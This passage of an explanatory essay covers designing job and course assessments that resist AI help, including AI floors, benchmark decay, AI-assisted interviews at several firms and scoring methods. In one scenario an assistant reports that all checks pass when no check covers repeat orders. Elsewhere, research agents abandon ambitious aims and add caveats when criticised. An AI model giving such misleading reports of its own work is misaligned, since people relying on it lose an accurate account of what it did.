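Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, still fails almost completely at version 3. An employer could make it the pinned model in a supervised room, and the games would still require the candidate's own reasoning. For tests taken at home, blocking the internet would not be enough to protect the older grid puzzles. The winner of a 2026 competition scored 91% on version 2, up from 24% for the previous year's winner, and Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning programs are open source and run offline.

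### Games on a candidate's own screen

Some employers used game-like tests before chatbots existed. The consultancy McKinsey, for example, has screened applicants with Solve, a game in which they build a food chain for an ecosystem. Such a test works against a candidate who can only copy and paste text. It is much less effective against an agent that can see the screen and click, or a candidate who photographs each turn and makes the move the AI suggests.

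The ARC-AGI results suggest that the best models can now handle the reasoning in many games of this kind. They do not show whether models can also operate an employer's website, because ARC Prize connects models to its games through purpose-built software. *GUI-Primitives* (2026) tested whether models could find the right target on a screen from a spatial instruction. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded 31% to 32% of the time. That model is several releases old, and a candidate can click where a model says to, so employers should not count on the interface to protect a test. A short time limit for each move would make it harder to relay moves from a model, but would also make the score depend on speed.

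### Whether the job needs the ability

A spatial puzzle can be valid in a test if the job requires spatial ability. Lynch and Raju cite research in which this ability predicts who studies science and engineering and who succeeds in these fields. In studies spanning more than 50 years, adolescents' spatial scores helped predict their later achievements in these fields even after researchers accounted for mathematical and verbal scores. A company that hires mechanical designers therefore has a reason to test mental rotation whether or not an AI can do it.

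A company that hires copy editors has no such reason to use spatial puzzles. If it switches to them, its scores will partly reflect who can rotate shapes instead of who was willing to copy from an AI, and that matters just as little in the job. The test may look better because the scores spread out again, but the new spread is also construct-irrelevant variance.

Spatial puzzles put some groups of candidates at a disadvantage. Lynch and Raju note that spatial ability differs by gender and socioeconomic status and that training improves it, so candidates who have had practice gain an advantage. A 1995 meta-analysis by Daniel Voyer and colleagues put men's average on mental rotation tests 0.56 standard deviations above women's. If both groups have normally distributed scores with the same spread, 39% of men would reach a pass mark that 20% of women reach. The women's pass rate would then be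 about half the men's, and under a long-standing US rule of thumb, anything below four-fifths is a warning of adverse impact. An employer may be able to justify such a gap if the job depends on mental rotation, but not on the grounds that AI does the task badly, because that has no bearing on what the job requires.

A blind applicant cannot attempt a puzzle that exists only as a picture, and an applicant who relies on magnification may be unable to see two views at once. The usual remedy is a written description that screen-reading software can read aloud. But a description may also make the puzzle easier for an AI to solve, as the text versions of rotation and folding tasks suggest. The employer would then have to supervise that candidate more closely than the others, provide a physical model to handle, or replace the question. All three are easier to arrange for a skill the job needs than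 for one the designer added to block an AI.

### The case for testing general problem-solving

Defenders of puzzle tests can reply that the particular puzzle hardly matters, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and this general cognitive ability predicts performance in many jobs. A new puzzle might measure it better than questions candidates have practised. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* says that the benchmark's games combine novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, which real tasks also demand.

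The reply has some merit, but the estimates supporting it have fallen. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between general ability and job performance at 0.51. Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered it to 0.31 in 2022, after removing an overcorrection that had also inflated the figures for work samples. In 2024 they estimated 0.22 from studies conducted this century. Their 2022 analysis gave 0.40 for tests of job knowledge, so for many jobs an employer would do better to test what candidates know about the work.

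These figures are also for ability tests that usually combine several kinds of question. A single type of puzzle is a weaker measure. If it correlates at 0.5 with general ability and predicts performance only through that ability, its correlation with performance would be 0.11 to 0.16, depending on which of the two recent estimates is right. An employer who wants to measure general ability can give an established test under supervision and without AI, regardless of which tasks current models do badly.

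### An accounting test with a warehouse drawing

Suppose a firm tests applicants for a junior accounting job by asking them to value the goods in a company's warehouse at the end of the year. Some pallets are damaged and will sell for less than they cost, so applicants must know to value those at their selling price. The AI assistant gets this right every time, so the designer replaces the written stock list with two drawings of the warehouse from opposite corners. Damaged pallets carry red tags, and some tags are visible from only one side. Applicants have to match the two views to count the damaged pallets without counting any twice.

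The assistant now miscounts and fails nearly every run, so the item has a low floor. But an applicant who can match the views only has to count the pallets, type the number into the assistant and let it do the accounting. Suppose that half of 100 applicants know the valuation rule, that 60% in each half can match the views, and that everyone uses the assistant:

| | Can match the views | Cannot match the views |
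|---|---|---|
| Knows the valuation rule | 30 pass | 20 fail |
| Does not know the rule | 30 pass | 20 fail |

Half of those who pass know the rule, and so do half of those who fail, so the scores contain no information about accounting. When a task combines a step that AI can do with one that it can't, candidates with AI differ only on the step it can't do, which here is spatial. If the firm kept AI out of the test, all 30 applicants who passed would know the rule, but 20 of the 50 who knew it would still fail because of the drawing.

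The firm could ask the original question in a supervised room without AI. The drawings may belong in the test if the job involves checking stock in warehouses, but AI assistants may soon be able to answer questions about them. OpenAI's *Evaluating Grounded Spatial Reasoning with GPT-5.5* (May 2026) tested whether the model could read an empty office floor plan, decide what each room was for and place furniture in it. The model still misjudged the purpose of some rooms and needed ordinary code to fix collisions between desks. Matching two views of a warehouse is closer to the questions in MindCube-Tiny, on which GPT-6 Astra already scores 84%.

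## How longer reasoning, tools and new models shorten a test's life

A test item can get easier without any change in wording, because candidates get more help from AI. They can let a model reason for longer, give it tools, run it in a better harness, pass it a hint or switch to a newer model. All of these except the newer model may already be available when the designer writes the item. A designer who tries the item only on a chatbot's default setting can therefore underestimate the AI floor from the start.

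Vira and Harris (2026), in *Spatial Competence Benchmark*, measured the effects of reasoning and tools separately. They gave three models 285 questions in geometry and planning and used programs to check the answers. The first two rows below come from their results, and the rest come from studies discussed in earlier sections. These are large effects, chosen to show what each change can do. Scores on most items will change less.

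| What changes | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.2 on 75 geometry questions, limited to 1,024 tokens and then to 32,768 | 4% | 76% |
| Tools | GPT-5.2 on 25 triangulation questions, without and with code and web search | 16% | 64% |
| Harness | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, in the standard harness and in one that preserves its reasoning | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Hints | ChatGPT 5.2 on a rotation test, with one prompt and then with several, some of which told it which answers were right | 3% | 46% |
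| New model | GPT-5.6 Sol and then GPT-6 Astra on folding puzzles | 10% | 69% |

### Reasoning effort

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A reasoning model writes extra tokens before it answers, in which it can try an approach, check the result and start again. A higher effort setting lets the same model write more of these extra tokens.

The gains eventually stop. When Vira and Harris doubled GPT-5.2's limit again, to 65,536 tokens, its score fell from 76% to 73%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at 55%. The low starting scores also overstate what a candidate would gain, because a 1,024-token limit leaves a model almost no room to reason and few people would use it that way.

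ARC Prize published a comparison closer to the choice a candidate has between settings. On the second version of its grid puzzles, Claude Opus 5 scored 88.3% at the "High" setting and 90.4% at "Max". On the easier first version, it scored 97.5% at both. Results varied more on individual puzzles. Of 120 public puzzles from version 2, Opus 5 solved eight only at Max and three only at High. Some of this variation is probably luck, but a designer should still test each item at more than one setting, starting with the highest.

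Time pressure makes it tempting to skip this. ARC Prize had so little time with Opus 5 that it ran version 3 only at the High setting. Hume nearly sent candidates a test that AI could beat by reasoning for longer. Turner, who teaches data science at the University of Virginia, wrote in *How do you design AI-resistant assignments?* (2025) that extended-thinking modes made it feel impossible to design AI-resistant take-home work for undergraduates and first-year graduate students.

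### Tools, harnesses and hints

A model with a code tool can write a program, run it and use the output in its answer. This helps most when ordinary software already solves the problem. In Delaunay triangulation, the solver joins a set of points into triangles so that no point lies inside the circle through any triangle's corners. Solving this by reasoning alone means checking many circles, but a standard software library does it in one call. Tools raised scores on this task by 36 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, 48 for GPT-5.2 and 56 for Sonnet 4.5.

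Across all the questions the gains were only 3 to 9 points, because tools lowered some scores. Gemini fell from 100% to 50% on a set of ten topology questions. Vira and Harris suggest that using tools can interfere with reasoning that already works, though they ran each question only once, so chance may partly explain the drop. Such losses don't make an item safer, because a candidate can switch the tools off. The floor is therefore the better of the two results, and designers need to run the item both with and without tools.

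The tools in this experiment included web search as well as code, so the gains can't be attributed to code alone. Search also puts a real test at risk, because if a former candidate has posted the question and a good answer, the model may find them.

A harness is software that runs a model's work in a loop, returning any errors, keeping notes and prompting the model to try again. Some tasks need this because the model cannot foresee the result of each step. In one of Vira and Harris's tasks, three models had to plan a series of blasts to level a piece of ground without seeing what each blast did. All three scored zero, with and without tools. A harness that let the same models run the simulator between blasts might change that result. Harnesses also improve between model releases, so a test designer cannot try them all in advance.

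Whether a hint counts as a shortcut depends on what the candidate must know to give it. An engineer who tells a model that a program could run twice as fast may be using skill. But if somebody posts the best possible score online, the next candidate can give the same hint without that skill.

### Why questions that models fail decay quickly

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of expert-level academic questions released by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI in early 2025. Peh and colleagues note that its makers admitted a question only if leading models failed it. In the paper that introduced the benchmark, Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8%. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The later score reflects both better models and the use of tools, so it does not show how much each contributed.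 If every question's floor equalled these averages, the share of information each question keeps would have fallen from 85% to 15% in under two years.

Part of the decay can happen before models improve. Suppose a designer writes 1,000 questions. A model always answers 600 correctly, answers 200 correctly half the time, and never answers the other 200 correctly. The designer runs the model once on each question and keeps the 300 or so that it fails. About 100 of these are questions it answers correctly half the time, so on a second run the same model will get about 50 of the 300 right, or 17%. If the designer instead ran the model five times on each question and kept only those it failed every time, only about six of those 100 questions would remain.

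The bigger problem is that many of the surviving questions are only slightly too hard for the model, because a designer who keeps adding difficulty until the model fails will usually stop soon after it does. That small margin gives little protection. On the logistic curve from the earlier sections, the improvement from 10% to 69% on the folding puzzles equals a gain of about 3 units of ability. If a new model gained as much on a question with a floor of 0.05, the floor would rise to 0.51. Even a floor of 0.01 would rise to 0.17, above a ceiling of 0.10. Few model releases bring a gain that large on one kind of task. But questions that are hard for the same reason tend to become easy together, so the designer may have to replace most of a test at once.

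Keeping only the questions that a model fails also collects faulty questions, because a correct answer is marked wrong whenever the answer key is wrong. Suppose 2 of every 100 questions have a wrong key and the model solves 80% of the sound ones. About 20 sound questions remain along with the 2 faulty ones, so 9% of the remaining questions are faulty. If a stronger model solves 95% of the sound ones, the faulty share rises to 29%. People therefore have to check the questions that AI fails more carefully as AI improves.

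### How fast new models arrive

The best recent evidence on the pace of improvement comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

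The second version of Hume's test lasted about six months in 2025, mostly within that earlier period. If it takes a fixed amount of AI improvement to defeat a test, a similar test would now last about three months, or between two and nearly five months across METR's range. This estimate is rough because METR measured average scores on an index of benchmarks, while one trick can be enough to defeat a test. Candidates also benefit from a company's internal progress only when it releases a model.

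The estimate is uncertain. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, and readers cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI helping with the research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. A designer planning a test for 2027 shouldn't assume that checking it as often as new models came out in 2025 will be enough.

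### Whether open-ended tasks last longer

METR's estimate covers tasks with clear answers, which employers also like because software can mark them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, a test that asks candidates to choose a research direction or design a system should stay useful for longer than one that asks for the fastest program.

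*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment testing AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions from two unpublished papers. Each question went to an agent with six days and $3,000 of model usage. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' work as if it were a conference submission. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the reviewers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

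The agents' mistakes were mostly failures of judgment. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness, and saw nearly all the same failures. This suggests the first harness was not the main cause.

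The experiment shows a gap, but two papers reviewed at one time cannot show that the gap is growing. All three people who made the "growing chasm" claim also worked on the experiment, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Stronger models have appeared since. A leading conference also has much higher standards than a hiring test. An AI-written paper that the conference rejects may still be better than anything an ordinary applicant could write in an afternoon, and the applicant could submit it.

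Open-ended work is also hard to mark consistently. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the variation in review scores was subjective. If a single marker's scores have a reliability of 0.5, an employer needs four independent markers to reach 0.8. At an hour per script, four markers would need 400 hours in total to mark 100 applicants, and the scores would still depend partly on which task each applicant happened to get.

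Using AI to mark tests saves time, but AI markers can still disagree. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI models reviewed the same five papers written by AI agents. Gemini 4 Argon gave them an average score of 5.4, and Muse Wonder gave them 4.1. They differed most on a paper that Gemini would have accepted after minor revision but that one of Muse's two reviews rejected. A marker's severity matters less if every candidate gets the same marker, but disagreements like this one can still change who passes.

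Marking costs also make it hard to show that an open-ended item resists AI. For a project like those in the experiment, the 29 clean runs needed for a ceiling of 0.10 could require $87,000 in model usage in total, plus days of expert review for each run. An employer would more likely try the task only a few times, which is too few to establish that ceiling.

Open-ended tasks probably last longer than checkable ones of similar length, but the evidence is thin, and the money saved on redesign may be spent on marking. A designer can get some of the benefit more cheaply by asking for a judgment within a short task and giving markers a list of specific points a good answer must contain. Questions that candidates answer with the AI switched off last longest, because better models don't help candidates who can't use them.

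### Unequal access and pinned models

When candidates choose their own AI, those who can pay for a stronger model or a faster mode have an advantage. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, so an attempt that generates 200,000 tokens costs $8 plus input charges. An optional fast mode doubles the price and generates tokens up to 2.5 times as fast. In a two-hour test, a candidate using it could get as much output as the standard mode would generate in five hours.

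The advantage depends on the task. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, but is worth using for difficult, complex or long tasks. Designers often make a task harder or longer to keep AI from solving it, which may widen the gap between candidates with different models. Suppose an item has a floor of 0.1 with a free model and 0.7 with a paid one. Two equally skilled candidates whose ability equals the item's difficulty would pass 55% and 85% of the time, solely because they used different models.

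Employers can give every candidate the same assistant by pinning the model version and fixing the effort setting, tools and harness. They must also supervise the test so that candidates cannot use other models. The test then loses validity more slowly, because candidates have no access to new releases.

A test that keeps using the same model drifts away from the job. An employee hired in December may use a model two generations newer than the one in the test. Someone who was good at catching the older model's arithmetic mistakes may be no better than others at catching the newer one's subtler errors. The test could also penalise people who are used to delegating long tasks, because they have to break the work into small steps for the older model.

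Until researchers know how far skill with one model carries over to the next, a reasonable compromise is to keep one model for a whole round of hiring, so that all competing applicants have the same assistant, and to consider upgrading between rounds. Universities can do the same between terms. An employer using an outside provider's model may have to upgrade anyway when the provider withdraws it.

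### A maintenance routine

Peh and colleagues treat a change of model as a change of test form, which means a new version whose scores may not be comparable with the old ones. Their rule is to measure every floor again, retire the items that no longer qualify and link the two sets of scores. Together with the effects of effort and tools, this gives a routine:

1. Before using an item, test it at the highest effort setting that candidates can reach, with tools on and off, in the best harness they could easily use.
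2. In a test taken at home, repeat this whenever a company releases a strong new model or a major new mode. In a supervised test, repeat it before changing the pinned model or its settings.
3. Start each check with a few runs, and complete the full set only for items that survive.
4. Retire or revise any item whose floor has risen above the ceiling, and keep spare items ready.
5. Link scores from the old and new versions before comparing people who took different ones.

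For an item that software can mark, the runs are affordable. At Fable 5.2's price, 29 runs of 200,000 output tokens each cost $232.

In the version of the online shop's debugging task where the payment provider's message arrives partway through, the shop supervises the test and sets a ceiling of 0.10. The designer tests the strategy of relaying the message to the assistant. At the highest effort setting, with the code tool on, the assistant fails all 29 runs. It ignores how the message affects orders already in progress. The designer gets the same result with the tool off, confirms that a good engineer can finish the task, and puts the item into use.

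Three months later the shop's engineers switch to a newer assistant, and the shop wants the test to match. The designer relays the message to the new assistant in ten runs, and it fully repairs the fault in four. The best estimate of the floor is now 0.4, with a 95% lower confidence bound of 0.15. At a floor of 0.4, the item keeps only 43% of its information. The designer retires it and writes a replacement, which needs its own full set of runs.

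The shop still has to compare new applicants with earlier ones. Peh and colleagues recommend doing this with anchor items, which appear in both versions of the test. Higher scores on the anchors are usually taken to mean that the new applicants are more able, but the new assistant may have made the anchors easier. Measuring the anchors' floors again would show whether the assistant can now solve them alone, but not whether it gives skilled people more help. Anchors that candidates answer without AI avoid this problem, but they measure unaided skill, which is only partly related to skill with AI.

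A larger employer can do without anchors by running both versions for a while and assigning applicants to them at random. Suppose 60 applicants take each version and average 65 on the old one and 71 on the new one. Random assignment should make the groups about equally able, so the employer can subtract 6 points from new scores when comparing them with old ones. If scores have a standard deviation of 15, the margin of error on that adjustment is about 5 points either way. With ten applicants in each group it would be about 13, so an employer that small should compare applicants only with others who took the same version.

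## Observing and scoring candidates while they work with AI

Once an employer has a task that the assistant cannot finish alone, it still has to decide what to observe and how to score it. Since 2025, a growing number of employers have run interviews in which candidates use AI in front of an interviewer. Several have published what they look for, but few explain how they score it, so the fullest account of scoring comes from the test that Peh and colleagues are designing.

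### What employers run

The design software company Canva was among the first to insist that candidates use AI in interviews. Newton, in *Yes, You Can Use AI in Our Interviews. In fact, we insist*, wrote in June 2025 that candidates for engineering jobs should bring tools such as Copilot, Cursor or Claude. The new interview replaced one on algorithms and data structures, because AI tools answered the old questions correctly in seconds. Canva used to ask for programs with fixed rules, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid simulation. Now it might ask for a system to control takeoffs and landings at a busy airport. Interviewers judge how candidates break the problem down, whether they find and fix faults in the AI's code, and whether the result is good enough for real use.

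*AI Interview Success* (Hörnlund, 2025) describes the same interview from the interviewer's side. Interviewers are not impressed by candidates who show off prompting techniques or rush to add features. When the interviewer asks a question, candidates should say what they think before they consult the AI. Newton writes that the interviews give "strong predictive signals" about performance but offers no figures.

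Elicit, which makes AI tools for researchers, lets candidates use their own computers and any tools they like. According to Elicit's *Engineering interviews in the era of agents*, the longer technical sessions contain more work than anyone can finish. Interviewers look at what candidates do first, whether they can explain their decisions, when they stop to check an assumption and how well they direct several agents at once. Elicit does not allow AI in its interviews on values, product sense and system design, or in some basic coding tasks.

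Meta and Google supply the assistant themselves. In October 2025, Meta began piloting a 60-minute round with a built-in assistant in place of one of two coding interviews. 404 Media's *Meta Is Going to Let Job Candidates Use AI During Coding Tests* reports that the company had asked its employees to volunteer for mock versions. Meta says it chose the format because it resembles the job and "makes LLM-based cheating less effective" (quoted from Wired in Senior Executive's *From Solo Coding to AI Collab*, 2025).

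Most details of Meta's round come from firms that coach applicants. Hello Interview describes a screen with the project's files on the left, an editor in the middle and the assistant on the right. It says both engineers and managers take the round, and that the other coding interview still bars AI. IGotAnOffer lists the skills that count, including navigating a large code base, handling a problem as it grows and correcting the AI's output.

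Google planned to pilot job interviews in which candidates use AI in the second half of 2026. *Google Is Testing a New Rule That Could Transform Job Interviews* (Shibu, 2026) summarises an internal document that Business Insider had seen. Applicants for junior and mid-level jobs on some US teams use Google's Gemini to study an existing code base, find its bugs and make it faster. Interviewers score their "AI fluency", which includes writing prompts, validating output and debugging. By October, Google required this fluency for engineering jobs, according to *Google diz que fluência em IA agora é exigida em vagas* (Fraga, 2026).

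The trading firm Jane Street has moved more cautiously. *Our software engineering interviews are changing (a little)*, from November 2026, describes new rounds that the firm has been trying on campus candidates since the summer. They involve less coding and more software design, checking code for quality and intent, and producing code with a language model. Most rounds are still ordinary coding interviews without AI, and the firm says it does not need a language model to recognise good instincts for building software. Many of its competitors have not gone that far. A student quoted in McMurray's (2026) *How technical interviews for the most elite $850k quant finance jobs* had "never been allowed to use AI" in on-site interviews with hedge funds and trading firms, although the firms were more relaxed about take-home projects.

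In January 2026, the coaching firm CaseBasix reported that the consultancy McKinsey was asking some final-round candidates in the United States to work through a business case with Lilli, its own AI assistant. According to CaseBasix, interviewers judge how candidates question Lilli's output and apply it to the client's problem, and do not expect technical knowledge of AI.

### What the tasks have in common

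Most of these tasks leave the requirements incomplete. Many start from code that somebody else wrote, contain errors to find, or include more work than the time allows. These features once made a task hard for AI, but none now guarantees that a candidate who relies on AI alone will score low.

An engineer at Elicit wrote a new take-home challenge in 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, which also beat Anthropic's engineering test, solved it almost immediately when the model came out that November. A coding tool could finish most of the technical tasks in Elicit's two-year-old interview within a couple of minutes. Elicit concluded that setting tasks just beyond what models can comfortably do leads to "constant rework", and that interviews should depend on prioritisation, taste and communication instead. The advice is sensible, but Elicit has no measurements showing that tests of these skills last longer.

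Incomplete requirements protect a test when only the interviewer knows the missing facts. The candidate then has to ask for them, and the answers come after the task has first been pasted into the AI, which makes the task structural in Peh and colleagues' sense. Seldo proposes a version in which one language model plays a customer and another helps the candidate build, so the employer can see who works out what to build. But a candidate could have the helper model write the questions for the customer model, so the designer would have to test that strategy before using the task.

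Tight time limits add stress, and they protect a test less than they used to because a candidate can run several agents at once. GitLab's *AI-Native Hiring Working Group*, a proposal from April 2026, rules out time pressure as a way of judging people. GitLab, which hosts software projects, used to ask candidates to review a proposed code change, but found that AI assistants could now spot 90% to 99% of the common problems. Its proposal keeps a written review and adds two one-hour sessions, one to design something new and one to add a feature to existing code. Every candidate would get the same assistant, so that scores reflect skill rather than the tools people already own. The group required at least three pilot interviews before making its recommendation, but three interviews can only expose problems such as a confusing task and can't show whether interviewers agree.

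In the Ticket-Based Pragmatic Assessment Framework, Romaniuk (2026) suggests taking tasks from the work a team is about to do. The employer starts from the job's stated responsibilities, the tickets (requests for work) a new employee would soon receive, and what someone needs to know to join the project. Candidates use their normal tools. Three "evidence gates" set out what the employer needs to see, and the employer stops interviewing once it has enough to decide. This should keep out questions about knowledge the job does not require.

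The framework is an untested proposal, and the survey published with it adds little support. The survey asked 911 people from online software communities to rate interviews from four periods since 2005. Four of the questions asked about different ways interviews depart from the job, and every respondent gave the same answer to all four within each period. Romaniuk discloses this and treats the four answers as one, but it is unlikely that all 911 people considered the questions separately. Real tickets also need to have their AI floor checked, since many teams now hand such work to agents.

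### Two candidates in the same hour

Elicit describes a candidate who spent the first ten minutes reading the specification and sketching an approach with an agent. The candidate marked which requirements could wait, found a gap in the specification and wrote down an assumption to fill it. Meanwhile, other agents researched software libraries and checked the plan for flaws. The candidate then had Claude Code write the program from the plan rather than the raw specification. The program was unfinished at the end, but the candidate could explain every choice. Other candidates switched off the tool's permission checks and accepted each change without reading it. Their programs sometimes half worked, and Elicit found these candidates easy to reject.

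The two approaches can lead to different results on the online shop's task. Suppose applicants get an hour, a copy of the payment code and this request: "Some customers pay twice. Fix it and sort out the refunds." They also get two smaller requests that they probably won't have time for. The interviewer plays the team lead, who knows that only the finance department can approve refunds but says so only if asked. After 20 minutes, a message from the payment provider rules out the most obvious fix.

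Amara reads the code and asks who approves refunds. She has the assistant trace what happens when a payment request times out, and they plan a repair. When the provider's message arrives, she drops that repair and asks for another. The assistant suggests blocking any second charge for the same amount on the same day. She realises this would also stop a customer who actually buys the same thing twice, so she has the assistant compare order numbers instead and tests both cases. She sends finance a list of the customers affected and leaves the smaller requests undone.

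Ben pastes in the request and accepts every change. After 12 minutes he has a repair and a script that sends refunds, and he has finished both smaller requests. When the provider's message comes, he pastes it in, and the assistant switches to blocking second charges for the same amount. The assistant reports in its summary that all the checks pass, which they do because nobody had written a check for repeat orders. Ben submits his work after 25 minutes.

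An interviewer who counts finished requests would prefer Ben, while one who goes by impressions would probably prefer Amara. But the second interviewer might also like a candidate who talks well about planning and never thinks of repeat orders, which matter more to the shop than the talk. *Why we let candidates use AI in our programming interviews*, by Anthony at the software firm Omnea, lists unusual cases and their consequences for the business among the things interviewers look for.

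### Counting errors caught and correct work spoiled

Amara found a fault in the assistant's suggestion. A candidate who rewrites everything the assistant produces might have removed the same fault, along with much that was correct. If the score counts only the errors caught, both get credit. Peh and colleagues therefore use signal detection theory, a method from psychology that separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they report a problem.

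Suppose a candidate checks an AI's draft that contains 6 planted errors and 10 true statements, some of them surprising. The hit rate, H, is the share of errors that the candidate corrects. The false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of true statements that the candidate changes. Sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who cannot tell errors from true statements changes both at the same rate and gets a d′ of 0.

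A short draft often produces rates of 0% or 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual remedy is to add a half to each count and one to each total. If the candidate corrects 5 of the 6 errors and changes 1 of the 10 true statements, the calculation runs as follows:

- H = 5.5/7 = 0.79, so z(H) = 0.79.
- FA = 1.5/11 = 0.14, so z(FA) = −1.10.
- d′ = 0.79 + 1.10, or about 1.9.

| Candidate | Errors corrected | True statements changed | d′ |
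|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 6 of 6 | 0 of 10 | 3.2 |
| Checks carefully | 5 of 6 | 1 of 10 | 1.9 |
| Is too suspicious | 6 of 6 | 4 of 10 | 1.7 |
| Changes nothing | 0 of 6 | 0 of 10 | 0.2 |
| Changes everything | 6 of 6 | 10 of 10 | −0.2 |

If only corrected errors counted, the candidate who changes everything would tie for first place. With d′, that candidate does no better than one who accepts the whole draft. Both should score exactly 0, and the small differences arise because the statistical correction changes the rate for the 6 errors more than the rate for the 10 true statements.

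One draft is not enough to rank candidates. The standard error of the careful candidate's d′ is about 0.8, so the gap between 1.9 and 1.7 could easily be due to chance. Using four drafts of the same size would halve the error.

How suspicious a candidate should be of a draft depends on what the draft is for. If a missed error does five times as much harm as a needless change, the candidate should change any statement with more than a 1 in 6 chance of being wrong. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 1 in 2. The instructions should therefore state who will use the draft and for what purpose.

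Peh and colleagues first tried to plant errors by telling the model to state a falsehood about the candidate's materials. It refused all five times and sometimes explained why, which would have revealed to candidates that errors were being planted. They now have the model write an honest draft, then use ordinary code to insert the errors. They choose kinds of error that other researchers have found common in machine-written summaries, such as claims the source does not support.

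An AI can also do the checking. The same model corrected every error in some drafts when it had the source. If it also leaves the true statements alone, any candidate can score 3.2 by asking it to compare the draft with the source. Designers should calculate the AI's own d′ before they use such a task. If it is high, candidates will have to check the draft without the AI.

### Marking the work regardless of who drafted it

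Peh and colleagues give identical work the same marks, even if a person wrote one piece and an AI wrote the other. They argue that the candidate is accountable for the work and that the recipient sees only the finished product. Deducting marks for AI drafting would also reward people for rewording sentences, and markers could not apply the rule consistently because they can't reliably tell who wrote what.

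The rule works only for items with a low AI floor, since on any other item it passes many of the people who copy.

Some marks come from the session record, but they are for what candidates did with the AI, not for who wrote a passage. The marker can see, for example, what a candidate told the assistant about the task and which data they gave to each tool. A candidate who never uses the AI fails the item because the session contains no evidence of skill with AI.

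Meta, by contrast, tells candidates that using its assistant is optional and does not affect the outcome. Jane Street tells applicants that they need no elaborate method for working with agents. Whether AI use should be optional depends on what the test is meant to measure. Candidates have to use some AI if assessors are to judge their skill with it, but assessors testing programming can disregard how much help a good programmer chose to take. An employer that calls the assistant optional should not then score candidates on their prompts.

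### Bands and ceilings

Peh and colleagues mark each item against a short list of objectives, which they group into ordered bands. A candidate meets an objective only by showing all the evidence for it. A band counts only when the candidate has met every objective in it and in the bands below. The passing standard is the skilled band. For the shop's task, the bands might look like this:

| Band | Objectives | Amara | Ben |
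|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | A retried payment no longer charges the customer twice | Met | Met |
| Basic | The existing checks still pass | Met | Met |
| Skilled | The repair takes account of the provider's message | Met | Met |
| Skilled | Customers can still place repeat orders | Met | Not met |
| Skilled | The decision on refunds goes to finance | Met | Not met |
| Upper | The repair also covers orders already in progress | Not met | Not met |

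Amara passes and Ben stays in the basic band. If the shop instead gave one point for each objective and each smaller request, both would score 5, because the routine work that the assistant did for Ben would make up for his blocking honest customers.

Serious errors cap the candidate's result. An error is serious if the marker can point to it in the work or in the recorded use of the AI, it would mislead the recipient or harm the organisation, and a competent person working without AI would almost never make it. The worst errors keep the result below the basic band, while carelessness, such as leaving a template field blank, keeps it below the passing standard. A fault that has already lost the candidate an objective does not also cap the result, so Ben is not penalised twice for the refund script. Leaks of private information are the exception. If Ben had pasted customers' card numbers into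 a tool that the shop had not approved, he would fall below the basic band however good the repair was.

Ceilings can be harsh. Amara would fail the item if her note to finance still contained the words "insert name here". When Peh and colleagues graded whole tests with only one item for each area of skill, candidates who made a single careless mistake failed that area and therefore the test. With two shorter items per area, candidates could make up for a careless mistake on one by doing well on the other, but they still failed the area if they leaked private information.

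All-or-nothing bands also magnify marking mistakes. Amara met five objectives. If a marker recognises each one 95% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, she gets the band she earned only 77% of the time. Peh and colleagues guard against this by having markers refer doubtful points to the person in charge of the test. A doubtful point does not count against the candidate until that person rules on it, and the ruling becomes a written principle for later markers.

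The test records how long candidates take but gives no marks for speed. A candidate who sends the AI's reply without reading it will always finish first, so marks for speed would reward copying.

When Peh and colleagues graded their 155 plain copiers by these rules, 69 fell below the basic band, 85 reached it, and one reached the passing standard, on an item they have since revised. More than half of the copied answers were correct and safe in what they covered, so a scheme with partial marks would have rewarded them. The result is encouraging, but the copiers were simulated and used only the plainest strategy, and the designers were still working out the rules while they ran the test.

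In another trial, an AI played different kinds of candidate on six items. The careful candidate passed five of them, so the rules can also fail good work. The AI was poor at playing bad candidates, because it mostly behaved sensibly even when told to share too much data or change too much text. Designers will learn more about whether a marker notices faults by inserting a fault into good work by hand.

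### When interviewers disagree

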